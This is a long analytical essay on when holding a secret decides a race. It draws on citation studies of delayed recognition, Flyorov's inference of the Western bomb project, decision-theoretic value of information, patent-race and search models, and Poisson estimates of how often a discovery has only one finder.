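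In 2025, the microbiologist José Penadés asked Google's AI co-scientist, a system built from language models, how certain pieces of DNA come to spread among many species of bacteria. His group had found an answer but not yet published it. Within two days the system had listed five hypotheses, with the group's answer at the top. Penadés later explained that the pieces of the answer were already in print in different places, including a 2023 paper by his own group that the system had been given. That makes the result much like Swanson's. This single striking case doesn't show how many of the system's other first choices would fail. Even a reliable system would give nobody an edge for long if every rival could run it on the same papers.

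### How long good papers go unnoticed

Swanson's case could be a rarity. Ke, Ferrara and colleagues (2015), in *Defining and identifying Sleeping Beauties in science*, looked for late recognition in 22 million papers from more than a century of science and social science. Researchers call a paper a sleeping beauty if others hardly cite it for years and then cite it heavily. To score each paper, the team drew a straight line from its citations in the year of publication to its citations in its best year, and measured how far the real figures fell below the line:

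B = the sum of (ℓ − c) ÷ max(1, c) over every year up to the best one,

where c is the number of citations in a year and ℓ is the height of the line in that year. A paper whose citations rise steadily scores zero. A paper that nobody cites until it is ten years old, when it gets ten citations at once, scores 45. The top score was 11,600, for a 1906 paper by the chemist Herbert Freundlich on how dissolved substances stick to surfaces. Its citations took off in 2002.

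The team found no natural boundary between sleeping beauties and other papers and concluded that late recognition is not exceptional. *"Smart Girls" versus "Sleeping Beauties" in the Sciences* (2016) calls it "more or less rare". Both descriptions can be true, depending on the cutoff score. A score of about 33 put a paper in the top 1 per cent, so the imaginary paper with ten late citations would qualify, but only 1,000 papers, or about 1 in 22,000, scored 318 or more.

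These extreme cases suggest looking outside a paper's own discipline. For about 80 per cent of the top 1,000 papers, at least three-quarters of the citations came from other disciplines. In 1977, Wayne Zachary published a study of friendships in a karate club that split in two. Hardly anyone noticed it for some 30 years, until network researchers began to use the club as a standard test for their methods. *Delayed Recognition; the Co-citation Perspective* (2020) is closer to Swanson's work. It found 1,196 pairs of papers, mostly in biochemistry, genetics and molecular biology, that others began to cite together only after a long delay.

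A late rise in citations does not prove that people had overlooked something useful. Citations to Karl Pearson's 1901 paper on fitting lines and planes to data began rising sharply in 2002, but statisticians had already used the technique it describes, principal component analysis, for decades, citing other works or none. Citations to William Hummers and Richard Offeman's 1958 recipe for graphite oxide began rising sharply in 2007, soon after physicists learned to isolate graphene, a sheet of carbon one atom thick. Chemists can make graphene from graphite oxide, and this became the recipe's main use, which nobody could have missed in 1958 because it did not exist yet. Cases like this suggest that a searcher might benefit from rereading old papers just after a new discovery, before rivals think to.

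Citations in scientific papers are also a poor guide to what inventors know. *Comparing scientific and technological impact of biomedical research* (2018) calculated the same score for 852,919 biomedical papers twice, once from citations in other papers and once from citations in patents. The correlation between the two scores was 0.09. A rival's engineers may therefore know a paper that scientists rarely cite, or be unaware of one that scientists cite often.

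Long neglect is not a promising sign either. According to van Raan, in *Dormitory of Physical and Engineering Sciences* (2015), the longer a deeply neglected paper has gone unnoticed, the less likely it is ever to attract attention, and its chances fall rapidly. Lists of "sleeping beauties", papers recognized only after long neglect, leave out the papers that nobody cited because they were not worth citing, but a searcher in the library will find both kinds.

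### Detecting what rivals hide

An idea that passes every test may already be known to a rival that is keeping quiet. Announcements are weak evidence, because a firm that claims a hidden breakthrough may be trying to attract investors, and one that denies having anything may be lying. A demonstration is better evidence, since it can prove what a method does without revealing how it works. But a rival that wants to stay hidden won't give one, so outsiders have to look for indirect signs.

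In 1942, the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that articles on nuclear subjects had disappeared from foreign journals, according to Scientific Russia's *В 1913 году родился русский физик Георгий Флёров*. Flyorov, who had co-discovered the spontaneous fission of uranium two years earlier, was then a Red Army lieutenant and had come across the journals by chance. He concluded that Western scientists were working on an atomic bomb and that their governments had made the work secret. He wrote to Stalin to recommend that the Soviet Union resume its own research and start building a bomb.

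Flyorov's inference from the missing papers worked because the field had recently been busy. If a subject normally produces two papers a month, arriving at random, the chance of seeing none for six months is e^(−12), or about 1 in 160,000, so chance is a very unlikely explanation for the gap. In a field that produces one paper a year, six months without a paper would be normal. Flyorov also knew enough physics to see that researchers were unlikely to have lost interest.

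The physicists who had stopped publishing might, however, have gone to do other war work, as had happened in Flyorov's own country. Kovalchuk, Fedoseeva and Yatsishina (2025), in *Kurchatov Institute for science of the Great Victory*, describe how Igor Kurchatov, who had supervised Flyorov's research, spent the autumn of 1941 protecting more than 50 ships from magnetic mines. An American who noticed that Kurchatov had stopped publishing on uranium and concluded that he was building a bomb would have been wrong. The timing still favoured Flyorov's interpretation, because Kovalchuk and colleagues date the disappearance of the papers to the end of 1940, a year before the United States entered the war.

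Some writers also point to an earlier silence, when American physicists did not respond to Flyorov and Petrzhak's discovery. JF Ptak Science Books, a bookseller's blog, offers another explanation, that Americans had good reason to keep their distance because the Soviet Union had signed a pact with Nazi Germany in August 1939.

Flyorov was right about the bomb, but his letter may have had little effect. Kovalchuk and colleagues note that spies had been sending Moscow reports on foreign bomb research since the autumn of 1941. On 28 September 1942, the government ordered uranium research to resume. *Bomb geographies*, by Högselius and Klüppelberg, attributes the Kremlin's new interest to the spies' reports. According to an archive's summary of a letter from Kurchatov to the secret police chief Lavrenti Beria, both the reports and pressure from Soviet scientists were responsible.

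The missing papers were good evidence that the Americans thought fission important enough to hide, which is useful to anyone who doubts that a bomb is possible. But Flyorov could not learn from them which methods the Americans had tried or which had failed. The Soviet Union relied on its spies for that. Kovalchuk and colleagues estimate that the spies' reports shortened the work on the Soviet bomb by about a year.

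## How much is a secret worth in a race, and when does it decide the winner?

Spies' reports saved Soviet physicists about a year of work on the atomic bomb, but they did not change who built it first, because the Americans had finished four years earlier. In a closer race, a year could have decided the winner. The value of knowledge depends on what its holder would have done without it and, in a race, on how rivals respond. We begin with the simpler case of someone who has no rivals.

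### A decision without rivals

Take a firm that can develop a new battery for $4 million. The battery has an even chance of working, and if it works it will earn $10 million. Going ahead is worth $1 million on average, since half of $10 million is $5 million and the firm spends $4 million either way. Now let the firm learn beforehand whether the battery will work. It then spends the money only if the answer is yes, so on average it makes

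0.5 × ($10 million − $4 million) = $3 million.

The value of information is the expected payoff with the information minus the expected payoff without it, which here is $2 million. If the firm cares only about its average profit, it should pay no more than that for any laboratory test, because even a perfect test could only give it the answer. *On the Value of Information Across Decision Problems* describes a common measure for a firm that dislikes risk, which is the most the firm should pay for the answer.

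Information is worth something only if it might change what the firm does. If development were free, the firm would go ahead whatever it learned, so the information would be worth nothing. A firm with no rivals cannot lose by learning something, because it can ignore what it has learned.

Ronald Howard, a professor of engineering at Stanford, set out this way of valuing information in a 1966 article, which Howard and Matheson (1984) reprinted in *Readings on the Principles and Applications of Decision Analysis*. His example is a company bidding for a contract. In millions of dollars, the company's own cost is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, and the lowest rival bid is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 2. The company wins if it bids less than that. Its best bid is $1.25 million, which wins three times in eight. If it could learn one or both of the unknown figures before bidding,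 it would do better:

| What the company learns | Average profit | Value of the information |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $281,000 | – |
| Its own cost | $292,000 | $10,000 |
| The lowest rival bid | $563,000 | $281,000 |
| Both | $583,000 | $302,000 |

In Howard's bidding example, knowing the rival bid is worth 27 times as much as knowing the cost. A company that knows the rival bid can go just below it and win the contract whenever it expects a profit, while one that knows only its cost can only adjust its price. Knowing both is worth slightly more than the sum of their separate values, so a secret may be worth less to a firm that lacks knowledge that complements it.

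This example represents the rivals only by a number drawn at random. They do not know that the company has learned their bid, and do not respond.

### Races in which earlier work gives no advantage

*Market Structure And Innovation* (Loury, 1979) models a race among identical firms in which the first to succeed wins the prize. Each firm pays for its research at the start, and spending more gives it a higher success rate. The race is memoryless because that rate stays constant throughout, so a firm that has searched for five years is no closer to success than it was on its first day.

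The chance of winning follows from the success rates. In any short interval, a firm with success rate λ succeeds with a chance of λ times the length of the interval. The chance that somebody succeeds is the sum of all the firms' rates times the same length. So when the first success comes, the chance that it belongs to a particular firm is that firm's rate divided by the sum of the rates. Past failures don't alter the rates, so this share is the same whenever the success comes. The chance that a firm has won by time t is therefore

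(λ ÷ S) × (1 − e^(−St)),

where S is the sum of all the rates. The second part is the chance that anyone has succeeded by then, and it approaches 1 as time passes.

Now give one of n equal racers a secret that multiplies its success rate by k. Its rate becomes k times that of each rival, and its chance of winning the race is

k ÷ (k + n − 1).

With ten racers, doubling one racer's speed raises its chance from 10 per cent to about 18 per cent. If the prize is $1 billion, the secret is worth about $82 million to a holder that cares only about its average winnings. A much more powerful secret may still leave the race open:

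| Speed multiplied by | Chance against one rival | Chance against nine rivals |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no secret) | 50% | 10% |
| 2 | 67% | 18% |
| 9 | 90% | 50% |
| 81 | 99% | 90% |

To have a 90 per cent chance of winning, a racer needs to be nine times as fast as a single rival, or 81 times as fast as each of nine rivals. To be 81 times as fast, it might have to know which of 81 equally promising approaches works while its rivals choose among them at random.

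The number of rivals also affects how much a modest secret is worth. Doubling a racer's speed adds about 17 percentage points to its chance of winning if it has one or two rivals, and about 8 if it has nine. If it has none, the secret cannot improve that chance, though the racer will finish sooner.

Christiano and Yudkowsky would put very different numbers into the formula. If Christiano is right, k is usually close to 1 for any one secret. In Yudkowsky's cases, rivals lack a piece they cannot succeed without, so their success rates are zero. Whoever holds that piece will win, however slowly they work, unless someone else finds it before the holder finishes.

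The formula assumes that the rivals are equally fast, that their successes are independent, and that they neither learn the secret nor change their spending. *Market structure and innovation* (Lee and Wilde, 1980) notes that the reward in Loury's model is also known in advance and goes only to the first firm. If the loser also gets part of the reward, the secret is worth less. In a two-firm race where the loser gets 30 per cent of the total reward, doubling one's speed is worth about 7 per cent of the total instead of 17.

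Rivals may well change their spending. In Loury's model, a firm that faces faster competition invests less, which would make the secret worth more than the formula implies. That result depends on firms paying all their costs at the start. Lee and Wilde instead assumed that firms pay as they go until one wins, and found that stronger competition makes each firm spend more. In that case, a firm with a secret may gain less than it hoped if its rivals notice that it has sped up.

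### Races in which progress accumulates

An engineering team that has spent two years building a jet engine is normally closer to finishing than one that started yesterday. *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* (1983), by Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues, showed that when progress accumulates like this, a tiny lead can be worth far more than the memoryless formula suggests.

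In their first model, two firms compete for a patent. A firm's success rate rises with the time it has spent on research, and each firm can see how much the other has done. One of them starts slightly earlier. The patent is valuable enough to repay one firm's research, but if both carried on until the discovery, both would lose money on average. The follower's reasoning runs as follows:

1. Early research loses money, because the success rate is still low. After enough of it, a firm's rate is so high that going on is profitable even if its rival never quits.
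2. The leader reaches this point first. Nothing the follower does after that can make it leave.
3. The follower is less experienced, and when the leader reaches that point the follower would still lose money by continuing. It would therefore quit.
4. Running until then and quitting is a losing plan, because the follower pays for the unprofitable early research and leaves before the profitable part. It does better to quit at once.

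The follower quits even if its chance of winning was almost as good as the leader's, so the leader has the race to itself, however short its head start. In a memoryless race, a secret that makes one of two racers 10 per cent faster raises that racer's chance of winning from 50 to about 52 per cent. An equally slight advantage could decide a race in which the follower quits.

The argument fails if the prize is large enough for both firms to profit by staying, since the follower then has no reason to leave. It also fails if second place is valuable. The Soviet Union did not abandon its bomb program when the United States used atomic bombs in 1945, because a bomb was still valuable to a state whose rival had one.

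Harris and Vickers (1985), in *Perfect Equilibrium in a Model of a Race*, studied two players advancing towards a finishing line. The winner often behaves exactly as if it had no rival, and otherwise the rival affects its behaviour only in the first stage. Each player's patience, efficiency and valuation of the prize help to decide who wins. A secret could therefore decide the race without making its holder any faster. If only one firm realizes how much the finished product will earn, it will be willing to keep going where a rival that expects less would give up.

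### Catching up

Fudenberg and colleagues found that a follower keeps competing if it has a chance of becoming the favourite, but not if it has only a small chance of winning from behind.

When the work comes in stages, a less experienced firm can overtake its rival by luck. Suppose each firm must make a preliminary invention before it can begin the final design. If the less experienced firm happens to make that invention first, its rival is a whole stage behind and may have to quit. Because either firm could get ahead this way, both may compete hard during the first stage, although there is room for only one of them in the second.

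Firms can also catch up when they learn of each other's progress late. In another of their models, the firms advance in steps, and each learns of the other's latest move only at the end of the period. Suppose that the prize is 100 and that in each period a firm can rest, take one step at a cost of 6, or rush two steps at a cost of 15. If both finish in the same period, the firm that has taken more steps wins the prize, and if they are level, each has an equal chance of winning it. These costs are invented, but the solution follows from the model.

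If both firms have four steps left, both rush. Each spends 30 over two periods for an even chance of winning 100, so each expects to make 20. If one firm has a secret that supplies a single step, and the other can see that it is behind, the follower quits with a chance of about 93 per cent and the leader's expected profit rises to about 78. If the secret supplies two steps, the follower always quits, and the leader finishes at the cheap pace and makes 88.

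A follower one step behind doesn't always quit. If the leader expected it to quit, the leader would slow down to save money, and the follower could then draw level by rushing. Each therefore has to be unpredictable. In the example, the leader has a 57 per cent chance of rushing and the follower has a 7 per cent chance.

One step is thus worth about 58 per cent of the prize, more than three times the value of doubling one's speed in a memoryless race against one rival. A small lead matters even more when firms learn of each other's moves sooner. If they could see each other's moves twice as often, the follower would compete only when it was no more than half a step behind, and with no delay it would compete only when the two were level.

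Other models have less extreme results. In the two-stage race in Grossman and Shapiro's *Dynamic R&D Competition* (1987), the leader works harder than the follower, and both work harder if the follower catches up. Harris and Vickers found a similar pattern in *Racing with Uncertainty* (1987), where effort rises as the gap narrows. In these models, a secret that puts its holder ahead would also widen the lead indirectly, by discouraging the firm behind.

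People seem to behave roughly this way. Kassab and Xie (2025) had participants invest in a laboratory version of a patent race, with complete information about the competition. On average, participants invested most when they were level, less when they were ahead, and least when they were behind. Starting behind lowered their chance of winning. But these participants knew the rules and the size of the prize, and firms searching for something new often don't.

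### When rivals cannot see the lead

A lead deters rivals only if they can see or infer it, because a follower that doesn't know it is behind has no reason to give up. *Private Information Acquisition and Preemption* (2022) points out that a company may be unable to see a competitor's breakthrough and may fall behind without noticing.

Suppose the secret puts its holder one step ahead in the step-by-step race, but the rival believes the firms are still level. The rival keeps rushing, so the holder has to rush too. Both finish in two periods, and the holder wins because of its extra step. It makes 70 after spending 30, compared with about 78 if the rival had seen the lead. The rival loses 30, most of which it would probably have saved by quitting.

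This holder loses only 8 by hiding its lead, because it is certain to win anyway. Where luck plays a larger part, the rival's departure is worth much more. In a memoryless race, a racer twice as fast as its only rival has a 67 per cent chance of winning if the rival stays and is certain to win eventually if the rival leaves. Such a holder would like its rival to know that it is ahead but not how it got there. A public demonstration can sometimes achieve this, though it may also show rivals where to look.

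Silence can discourage rivals too. Song and Zhao (2018), in *Dynamic R&D Competition under Uncertainty and Strategic Disclosure*, modelled a two-stage race in which nobody knows whether the first stage is possible. Each firm becomes more pessimistic the longer it fails and the longer it hears nothing from the other. Suppose that both firms start out thinking the first stage has an even chance of being possible, and that if it is, each has a success rate of 0.5 a year. If successful firms announce their results at once, then after two years of failure and silence the chance that the stage is possible has fallen to

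0.5e^(−2) ÷ (0.5e^(−2) + 0.5) ≈ 0.12.

A firm that knew only of its own failure would put the chance at about 0.27. In the model, a firm that succeeds early announces its result to secure the reward for the first stage. But a firm that succeeds when its rival is close to giving up says nothing, hoping the rival will conclude that the problem has no solution and leave.

When the holder of a secret shows that it has succeeded, a rival that already knew the technology was possible may quit because it learns that it is behind. The news may instead encourage a rival that doubted the technology was possible.

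### Private gain and public gain

Much of what a firm gains from a secret may come at the expense of its rivals. In the ten-firm race, doubling one firm's speed raises its chance of winning by about 8 percentage points and lowers the other nine firms' chances by the same total. If each firm's success rate was originally 0.1 a year, the average wait for the invention falls from twelve months to about eleven. With a $1 billion prize, the faster firm's expected winnings rise by $82 million, while the public gets the invention about a month sooner. That month may be worth far more than $82 million for a vaccine and far less for a slightly better razor.

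The economist Jack Hirshleifer argued in *The Private and Social Value of Information and the Reward to Inventive Activity* (1971) that information can profit the person who has it first without benefiting society. A trader who learns today what everyone will learn tomorrow can buy from people who would not have sold had they known. The trader gains at their expense, and if nobody produces anything differently as a result, the early knowledge has no social value, though people may still spend a great deal to get it.

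Hirshleifer also noticed that an inventor can make money without selling the invention. Eli Whitney, who invented the cotton gin, struggled to defend his patent, but he could have bought land suited to cotton before others realized that his machine would raise its value. A secret can therefore be worth a fortune even to someone who loses the race or never enters it. A person who knows only that a technology is about to succeed can invest in whatever it will make scarce. But investing on a large scale takes money, and large purchases may alert others.

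Private reward can also draw too many firms into a race. In Loury's model, each firm ignores how its own research lowers its rivals' chances of winning, so firms duplicate one another's work and together spend too much. Song and Zhao found that when a project's first stage is probably feasible but the research is expensive, a single firm would be more likely to complete the project than two competing firms. The competitors may both give up too early because each fears it is behind.

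### Selling a secret

An inventor without a factory or an army of engineers might prefer to sell a secret to someone who has them. Kenneth Arrow explained why this is difficult in *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention* (1962). A buyer cannot judge what the information is worth before hearing it, and no longer needs to pay afterward. Unless a strong patent makes it safe to describe the idea, the inventor has to ask the buyer to take its value on trust.

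In *Expropriation and Inventions* (1994), James Anton and Dennis Yao proposed that an inventor can tell one firm everything and still have bargaining power, because the inventor can also tell that firm's competitor. Suppose a firm would earn 100 from the idea as its only user but 30 if a competitor used it too. Once the firm has heard the idea, it cannot be made to pay for it, but it would lose 70 if the inventor told the competitor. The firm therefore has a reason to promise the inventor a share of the profits for as long as it remains the only user.

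The inventor's threat to take the idea to a second firm works only if that firm could use it and the first firm believes the inventor would really go there. The threat is also much weaker if the first firm would lose little profit by sharing the market. An inventor whose secret is useful to only one company cannot make this threat, and may do better to enter the race, if someone will lend the money.

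### When knowledge harms its holder

A lone decision-maker can always ignore unhelpful information, but Morton Kamien, Yair Tauman and Shmuel Zamir showed in *On the Value of Information in a Strategic Conflict* (1990) that having information can leave a player with rivals worse off. The harm comes from how rivals behave when they know the player has it.

Imagine two firms choosing between two routes to a technology. Only one route works, and each is equally likely to be the right one. The first firm chooses in public and the second chooses after watching it. A firm that takes the right route alone earns 12, but if both take it, competition cuts their profits to 4 each. The wrong route earns nothing.

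If neither firm knows which route works, the second learns nothing from the first firm's choice. It takes the other route to avoid sharing, and each firm earns 6 on average. If the first firm discovers which route works and the second firm knows that it has, the second copies the first firm's choice. Each then earns 4, so the discovery leaves the first firm 2 worse off.

The first firm cannot avoid being copied by promising to choose at random. If the second firm believed the promise and took the other route, the first firm could earn 12 by breaking its promise and using what it knew. The second firm can foresee this, so it will copy the first firm anyway.

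If the second firm doesn't know about the discovery, it takes the other route as before, and the first firm earns 12. The discovery is therefore worth 6 to the first firm if it stays secret, but −2 if the second firm knows that the first has made it. In that case, the first firm would pay up to 2 to be able to prove that it had learned nothing.

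## Do bigger prizes and more searchers make it harder to hold a secret alone?

In the two-route example, only one firm could make the discovery. In most races, the rival is searching too and may find the same thing. If Christiano is right that bigger returns attract more searchers, the most valuable secrets should be the hardest to hold alone. Simple probability supports this for a simple kind of race, but the conclusion can fail in several ways.

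### How many people find the same idea

In *Little Science, Big Science* (1963), Derek de Solla Price, a historian of science, compared discovery to 1,000 blindfolded men reaching into a tree with 1,000 apples. Each man has one chance in 1,000 of grasping any given apple, so the chance that all of them miss it is 0.999^1,000, or about 37 per cent. The chance that exactly one man grasps it is also about 37 per cent, which leaves about 26 per cent for two or more.

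The same calculation works for any number of searchers. Let m be the average number of people who find an idea independently, which is the number of searchers times each one's chance of finding it. If each chance is small, the number of finders follows what statisticians call a Poisson distribution. Nobody finds the idea with a chance of e^(−m), and exactly one person finds it with a chance of m × e^(−m). An idea that nobody finds gives nobody an edge, so the useful figure is the chance that an idea has one finder, given that it has any:

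m × e^(−m) ÷ (1 − e^(−m)).

For 1,000 ideas, the results are as follows (the last row adds up to 1,001 because of rounding):

| Average finders per idea (m) | No finder | One finder | Two or more | Share of found ideas with one finder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 905 | 90 | 5 | 95% |
| 1 | 368 | 368 | 264 | 58% |
| 3 | 50 | 149 | 801 | 16% |
| 5 | 7 | 34 | 960 | 3% |

As more searchers enter a field, anyone who finds an idea is less likely to be its only finder. But the number of ideas with a single finder rises from 90 to 368 before it falls, because newcomers mostly find ideas nobody else has found when the field is almost empty, and ideas somebody already has when it is full. If m is the average number of finders per idea, a new finder has a chance of e^(−m) of finding an idea nobody had, which creates a sole holder, and a chance of m × e^(−m) of finding one that exactly one person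 had, which ends that person's monopoly. The two chances are equal when m is 1, so sole holders are most common then.

A single firm never benefits from the rise. Its chance of being the only finder is its own chance of success times e^(−r), where r is the average number of rivals who find the idea. With no rivals, a firm with a 5 per cent chance of finding an idea has the same chance of holding it alone. That chance falls to 1.8 per cent if r is 1, and to 0.03 per cent if r is 5. As a young industry grows, the number of firms with secrets of their own might therefore rise even as each firm becomes less likely to have one.

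None of this shows what m is in practice. Famous cases of shared discovery cannot settle it, however many we collect, because they leave out every idea that had only one finder. That is true of the list of nearly 150 that Ogburn and Thomas compiled in 1922, which Clancy mentions in *How common is independent discovery?*

### How long the first finder stays alone

Two people who find the same idea rarely do so on the same day, and until the second one succeeds, the first is a sole holder. In a memoryless race, where each searcher's success rate stays constant, the average length of this lead is easy to work out. When the first of n searchers succeeds, n − 1 are still looking. If each has a success rate of λ, their combined rate is (n − 1)λ, so the average wait for the next success is

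1 ÷ ((n − 1)λ).

The chance that the lead lasts at least a time T is e^(−(n−1)λT). With a success rate of 0.1 a year, so that one searcher working alone would need ten years on average, the figures are:

| Searchers | Average lead | Chance that it lasts a month | Chance that it lasts a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 years | 99% | 90% |
| 11 | 1 year | 92% | 37% |
| 101 | About 5 weeks | 43% | About 1 in 22,000 |

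The effect of more rivals depends on how long the holder needs to act on the secret. A mathematician who only has to submit a proof may need a few weeks, and has a fair chance of finishing before any of a hundred rivals makes the same discovery. A firm that needs a year to build a factory has almost no chance of staying ahead of that many rivals for that long.

The formula assumes that the others keep searching, learn nothing from the first success and don't improve with experience. If each searcher's success rate instead rises in proportion to the time it has spent searching, and one searcher alone would still take ten years on average, the average lead is about 5.9 years with 2 searchers, 1.6 years with 11 and six months with 101. Experience shortens the lead in a small race because the runner-up has also been improving, but lengthens it in a large race because someone succeeds early by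 chance, while the others' success rates are still low. A tenfold increase in searchers then cuts the lead only about threefold.

### Why a big prize draws a crowd

Suppose anyone can enter the race by paying a fixed cost F, and the first to succeed wins a prize P. If all searchers are equally good, each of n searchers can expect to win P ÷ n on average. Searchers keep entering as long as this exceeds F, so n rises to about P ÷ F, at which point the average entrant breaks even.

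If entry costs $10 million, a prize of $110 million attracts 11 searchers. If each searcher has a success rate of 0.1 a year, the winner's average lead is a year. Raising the prize tenfold, to $1.1 billion, attracts 110 searchers and cuts the average lead roughly tenfold, to just under five weeks.

The result depends on a real cost of entry. Loury found that if a firm can start with a tiny research budget, and each extra dollar buys less progress than the one before, every entrant expects some profit, however many there are. Profits reach zero only in the limit of infinitely many firms, so entry does not stop at P ÷ F.

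The prize may also depend on the lead. A patent may pay the winner the same amount however close the runner-up was, but a firm without one may earn large profits only until a rival catches up. Crowding then shrinks the prize, which discourages further entry. Suppose a firm earns $90 million a year while it is the sole holder, and entry again costs $10 million. Ten firms enter, and the average lead is about 13 months. If a sole holder instead earns $900 million a year, about 30 firms enter, and the lead falls only about threefold, to about four months.

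Evidence from drug discovery is mixed on whether firms behave this way. *Racing to Invest?* found that drug companies' research spending was only weakly related to their rivals' spending, after accounting for outside events that affected them all. So many firms may pursue the same opportunity when it appears, as the entry argument requires, without paying much attention to how many others are doing so. In that case, there is no reason to expect entry to stop at the point where profits vanish.

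People may also be slow to pursue prizes they seldom see anyone win. In *To Stand on the Shoulders of Giants*, Lampert, Meir and Teodorescu (2025) had groups of four players search a board of hexagons for hidden treasure. One hexagon in 20 held a treasure, and the treasures lay in clusters of three. The first find in a cluster earned 320 points and the others 80 each, while each search cost between 5 and 35 points. Players could see one another's successes but not one another's failures. In one version, only the player who found the first treasure in a cluster could dig up the other two, which made a first find more valuable. In the other, anyone could.

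The players searched more overall without protection, contrary to the standard economic argument that protection should increase searching. Lampert and colleagues attribute this to a known bias in which people who learn from experience give too little weight to rare events, so raising a reward they rarely receive has little effect on them. The result may not carry over from laboratory points to a billion-dollar prize, especially since investors can read about winners they have never met. If the bias does carry over, a large prize that is very hard to win will attract fewer searchers than P ÷ F, and whoever wins it will hold the secret alone for longer.

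### Treasure hunts

The Poisson model assumes that searchers choose where to look independently of one another. Firms can take their rivals into account, but they still may not divide the search among themselves, and *A Simple Model of Equilibrium in Search Procedures* (Fershtman and Rubinstein, 1997) explains why.

In the model, two players look for a prize hidden in one of many numbered boxes. Each decides how many search teams to pay for and learns how many the other chose. They then choose the order in which to open the boxes, without seeing which ones the other has opened. Two reporters might be in this position if both were phoning hotels one by one to find a visiting film star.

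Splitting the boxes evenly would save both players effort, but the arrangement wouldn't last. If one player follows a predictable order, the other can open each box just before the first gets to it and win almost every time. Both therefore open the boxes at random. By the time each has opened half of them, on average both have opened the same quarter and neither has opened another quarter. So when all the routes look equally promising, independent search can be a result of competition rather than an accident or a convenient simplification.

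In the model, a bigger prize can also shorten the lead without attracting new players. Suppose there are 1,000 boxes and a $100 million prize, and each team costs $4.96 million and opens one box per round. In equilibrium, each player hires ten teams and spends $49.6 million on an even chance of winning, which leaves almost no profit. If the loser kept searching, it would find the prize about 33 rounds after the winner on average. With a $1 billion prize, each player hires 100 teams, and the average gap falls to about three rounds.

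Fershtman and Rubinstein also consider what happens if one box is slightly more likely than the others to hold the prize. A lone searcher would open it first. In competition, neither player is certain to do so, because a player who always opened it first would be predictable. There is therefore some chance that neither opens it in the first round. Rivals can thus leave an idea untried for a time even though both know it is promising.

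Matros and Smirnov (2016), in *Duplicative search*, turned the boxes into an island. Two players choose how much of it to search, and if both find the treasure at once, they compete so fiercely that neither gains anything from it. If they cannot coordinate where they look, each searches so much that the other's expected profit falls to zero. The simplest version of the model lasts for a single period. If searching the whole island would cost $30 million, its solution for different prizes is:

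| Prize | Share of island each player searches | Nobody finds it | One player finds it | Both find it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $40 million | 25% | 56% | 38% | 6% |
| $60 million | 50% | 25% | 50% | 25% |
| $100 million | 70% | 9% | 42% | 49% |
| $1 billion | 97% | 0.1% | 6% | 94% |

The chance that one player finds the treasure alone rises and then falls, as it did in the Poisson model. Here there are always two players, so the rise and fall come entirely from changes in the size of the prize.

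Rivals who can coordinate even partially are much better off, because they no longer waste the entire prize. Matros and Smirnov mention several ways to do this without an agreement. Miners can see where other miners are moving their equipment, and a drug company can look up a competitor's patents or announced clinical trials. Matros and Smirnov also describe a model by Konrad (2014) in which each firm commits itself to one line of research and any two firms on the same line destroy each other's profits. In equilibrium, no two firms choose the same line, so every finder is alone, however many firms there are. In another model, by Erat and Krishnan (2012), the firms also commit themselves but still overlap, and more of them choose the more valuable lines, so the entry argument also applies to ideas within one field.

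The effect of extra firms therefore depends on how much firms lose when their research overlaps. According to *The road not taken*, a merger reduces both the variety of research projects and the amount of duplication, while fiercer competition between firms increases variety and reduces duplication. A firm that expects to earn nothing if a rival makes the same discovery has good reason to pursue a different project.

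Adding searchers can also make each of them search less. In *Treasure game*, where any number of players can watch one another search an island, they search too much if the island is small. If it is large, they hold back and let others rule places out. Curello (2023), in *Incentives for Collective Innovation*, found a similar problem among people who share a technology and divide their time between using it and improving it. As a group, they stop improving it no later than one person working alone would. A small improvement may even leave them all worse off, because it makes using the technology more attractive and they cut back sharply on research. Whoever finds such an improvement may do better to discard it. In such a group, adding people doesn't necessarily make another discovery more likely.

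### A crowd that looks in the same places

Counting the people in a field can give a badly wrong value for m. If 100 searchers each have a 5 per cent chance of finding a certain idea, five of them find it on average, and anyone who does has less than a 1 per cent chance of being alone, because the other 99 would all have to miss it. If 98 of them think the idea is ridiculous and never look into it, the field still has 100 people, but the average number of finders falls to 0.1. Anyone who finds the idea then has a 95 per cent chance of being alone, because only one other person is looking.

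The conditions that make a finder likely to be alone also make it likely that nobody finds the idea. The chance that at least one person finds it drops from over 99 per cent to about 10 per cent. Yudkowsky's suggestion that a trillion dollars could go into AI while the decisive system comes from an unusual project is plausible on these numbers, but it is also plausible that no such project succeeds.

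Even good public information can lead searchers to try the same route. Suppose ten firms can each try one of ten routes, exactly one of which works. If each takes a different route, exactly one firm will succeed. Now suppose a published result raises the chance that one particular route works to 30 per cent. If all ten firms take it, there is a 30 per cent chance that they all succeed and a 70 per cent chance that they all fail. If they fail, an eleventh firm that had avoided that route would have the other nine to itself.

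A searcher who is alone only because others dismiss the idea may also not stay alone for long. Suppose each searcher's 5 per cent chance of success is annual and two searchers take the idea seriously. If the first to succeed keeps quiet, the second will take another 20 years on average. If the success becomes public and the 98 sceptics start looking too, the average lead falls to just over ten weeks. That assumes the others learn only that the idea works. They will be faster if they can also see how it works.

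### Prizes that few can see or afford

In the entry argument, the number of searchers depends on the prize they expect, which can be far smaller than the real one. If they think there is a one in a hundred chance that a $1 billion prize exists, they will value the search at $10 million. If each entry costs $10 million, that is enough for only one searcher. Bitcoin seems to have been such a case. A fortune that looks huge in hindsight therefore doesn't show that many people were competing for it.

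A high cost of entry can have the same effect. A prize of $100 billion with an entry cost of $1 billion should attract no more searchers than a prize of $1 billion with an entry cost of $10 million, because the ratio of prize to cost is the same. It may well attract fewer, because most people cannot raise $1 billion. Suppose that only three firms can, and that each has a success rate of 0.1 a year. The first to succeed would then lead the second by five years on average, and making the prize ten times bigger would not bring in a fourth firm.

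Two things can weaken this protection. The three firms may respond to the bigger prize by hiring more teams, as the players do in the treasure hunts, which raises their success rates and shortens the lead. Investors who can see the prize may also lend a fourth firm the money to enter. High costs protect a sole holder best when the prize is also hard to see, because outsiders then can neither afford to enter nor persuade a lender to fund them.

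### Hard ideas and easy ones

Valuable ideas that remain undiscovered tend to be difficult, because people have usually found the easy ones already. The argument so far has ignored this difficulty, which could cancel the effect of a bigger prize. If a prize grows tenfold and attracts 110 searchers instead of 11, but each searcher's success rate falls from 0.1 a year to 0.01, the average lead only falls from twelve months to eleven.

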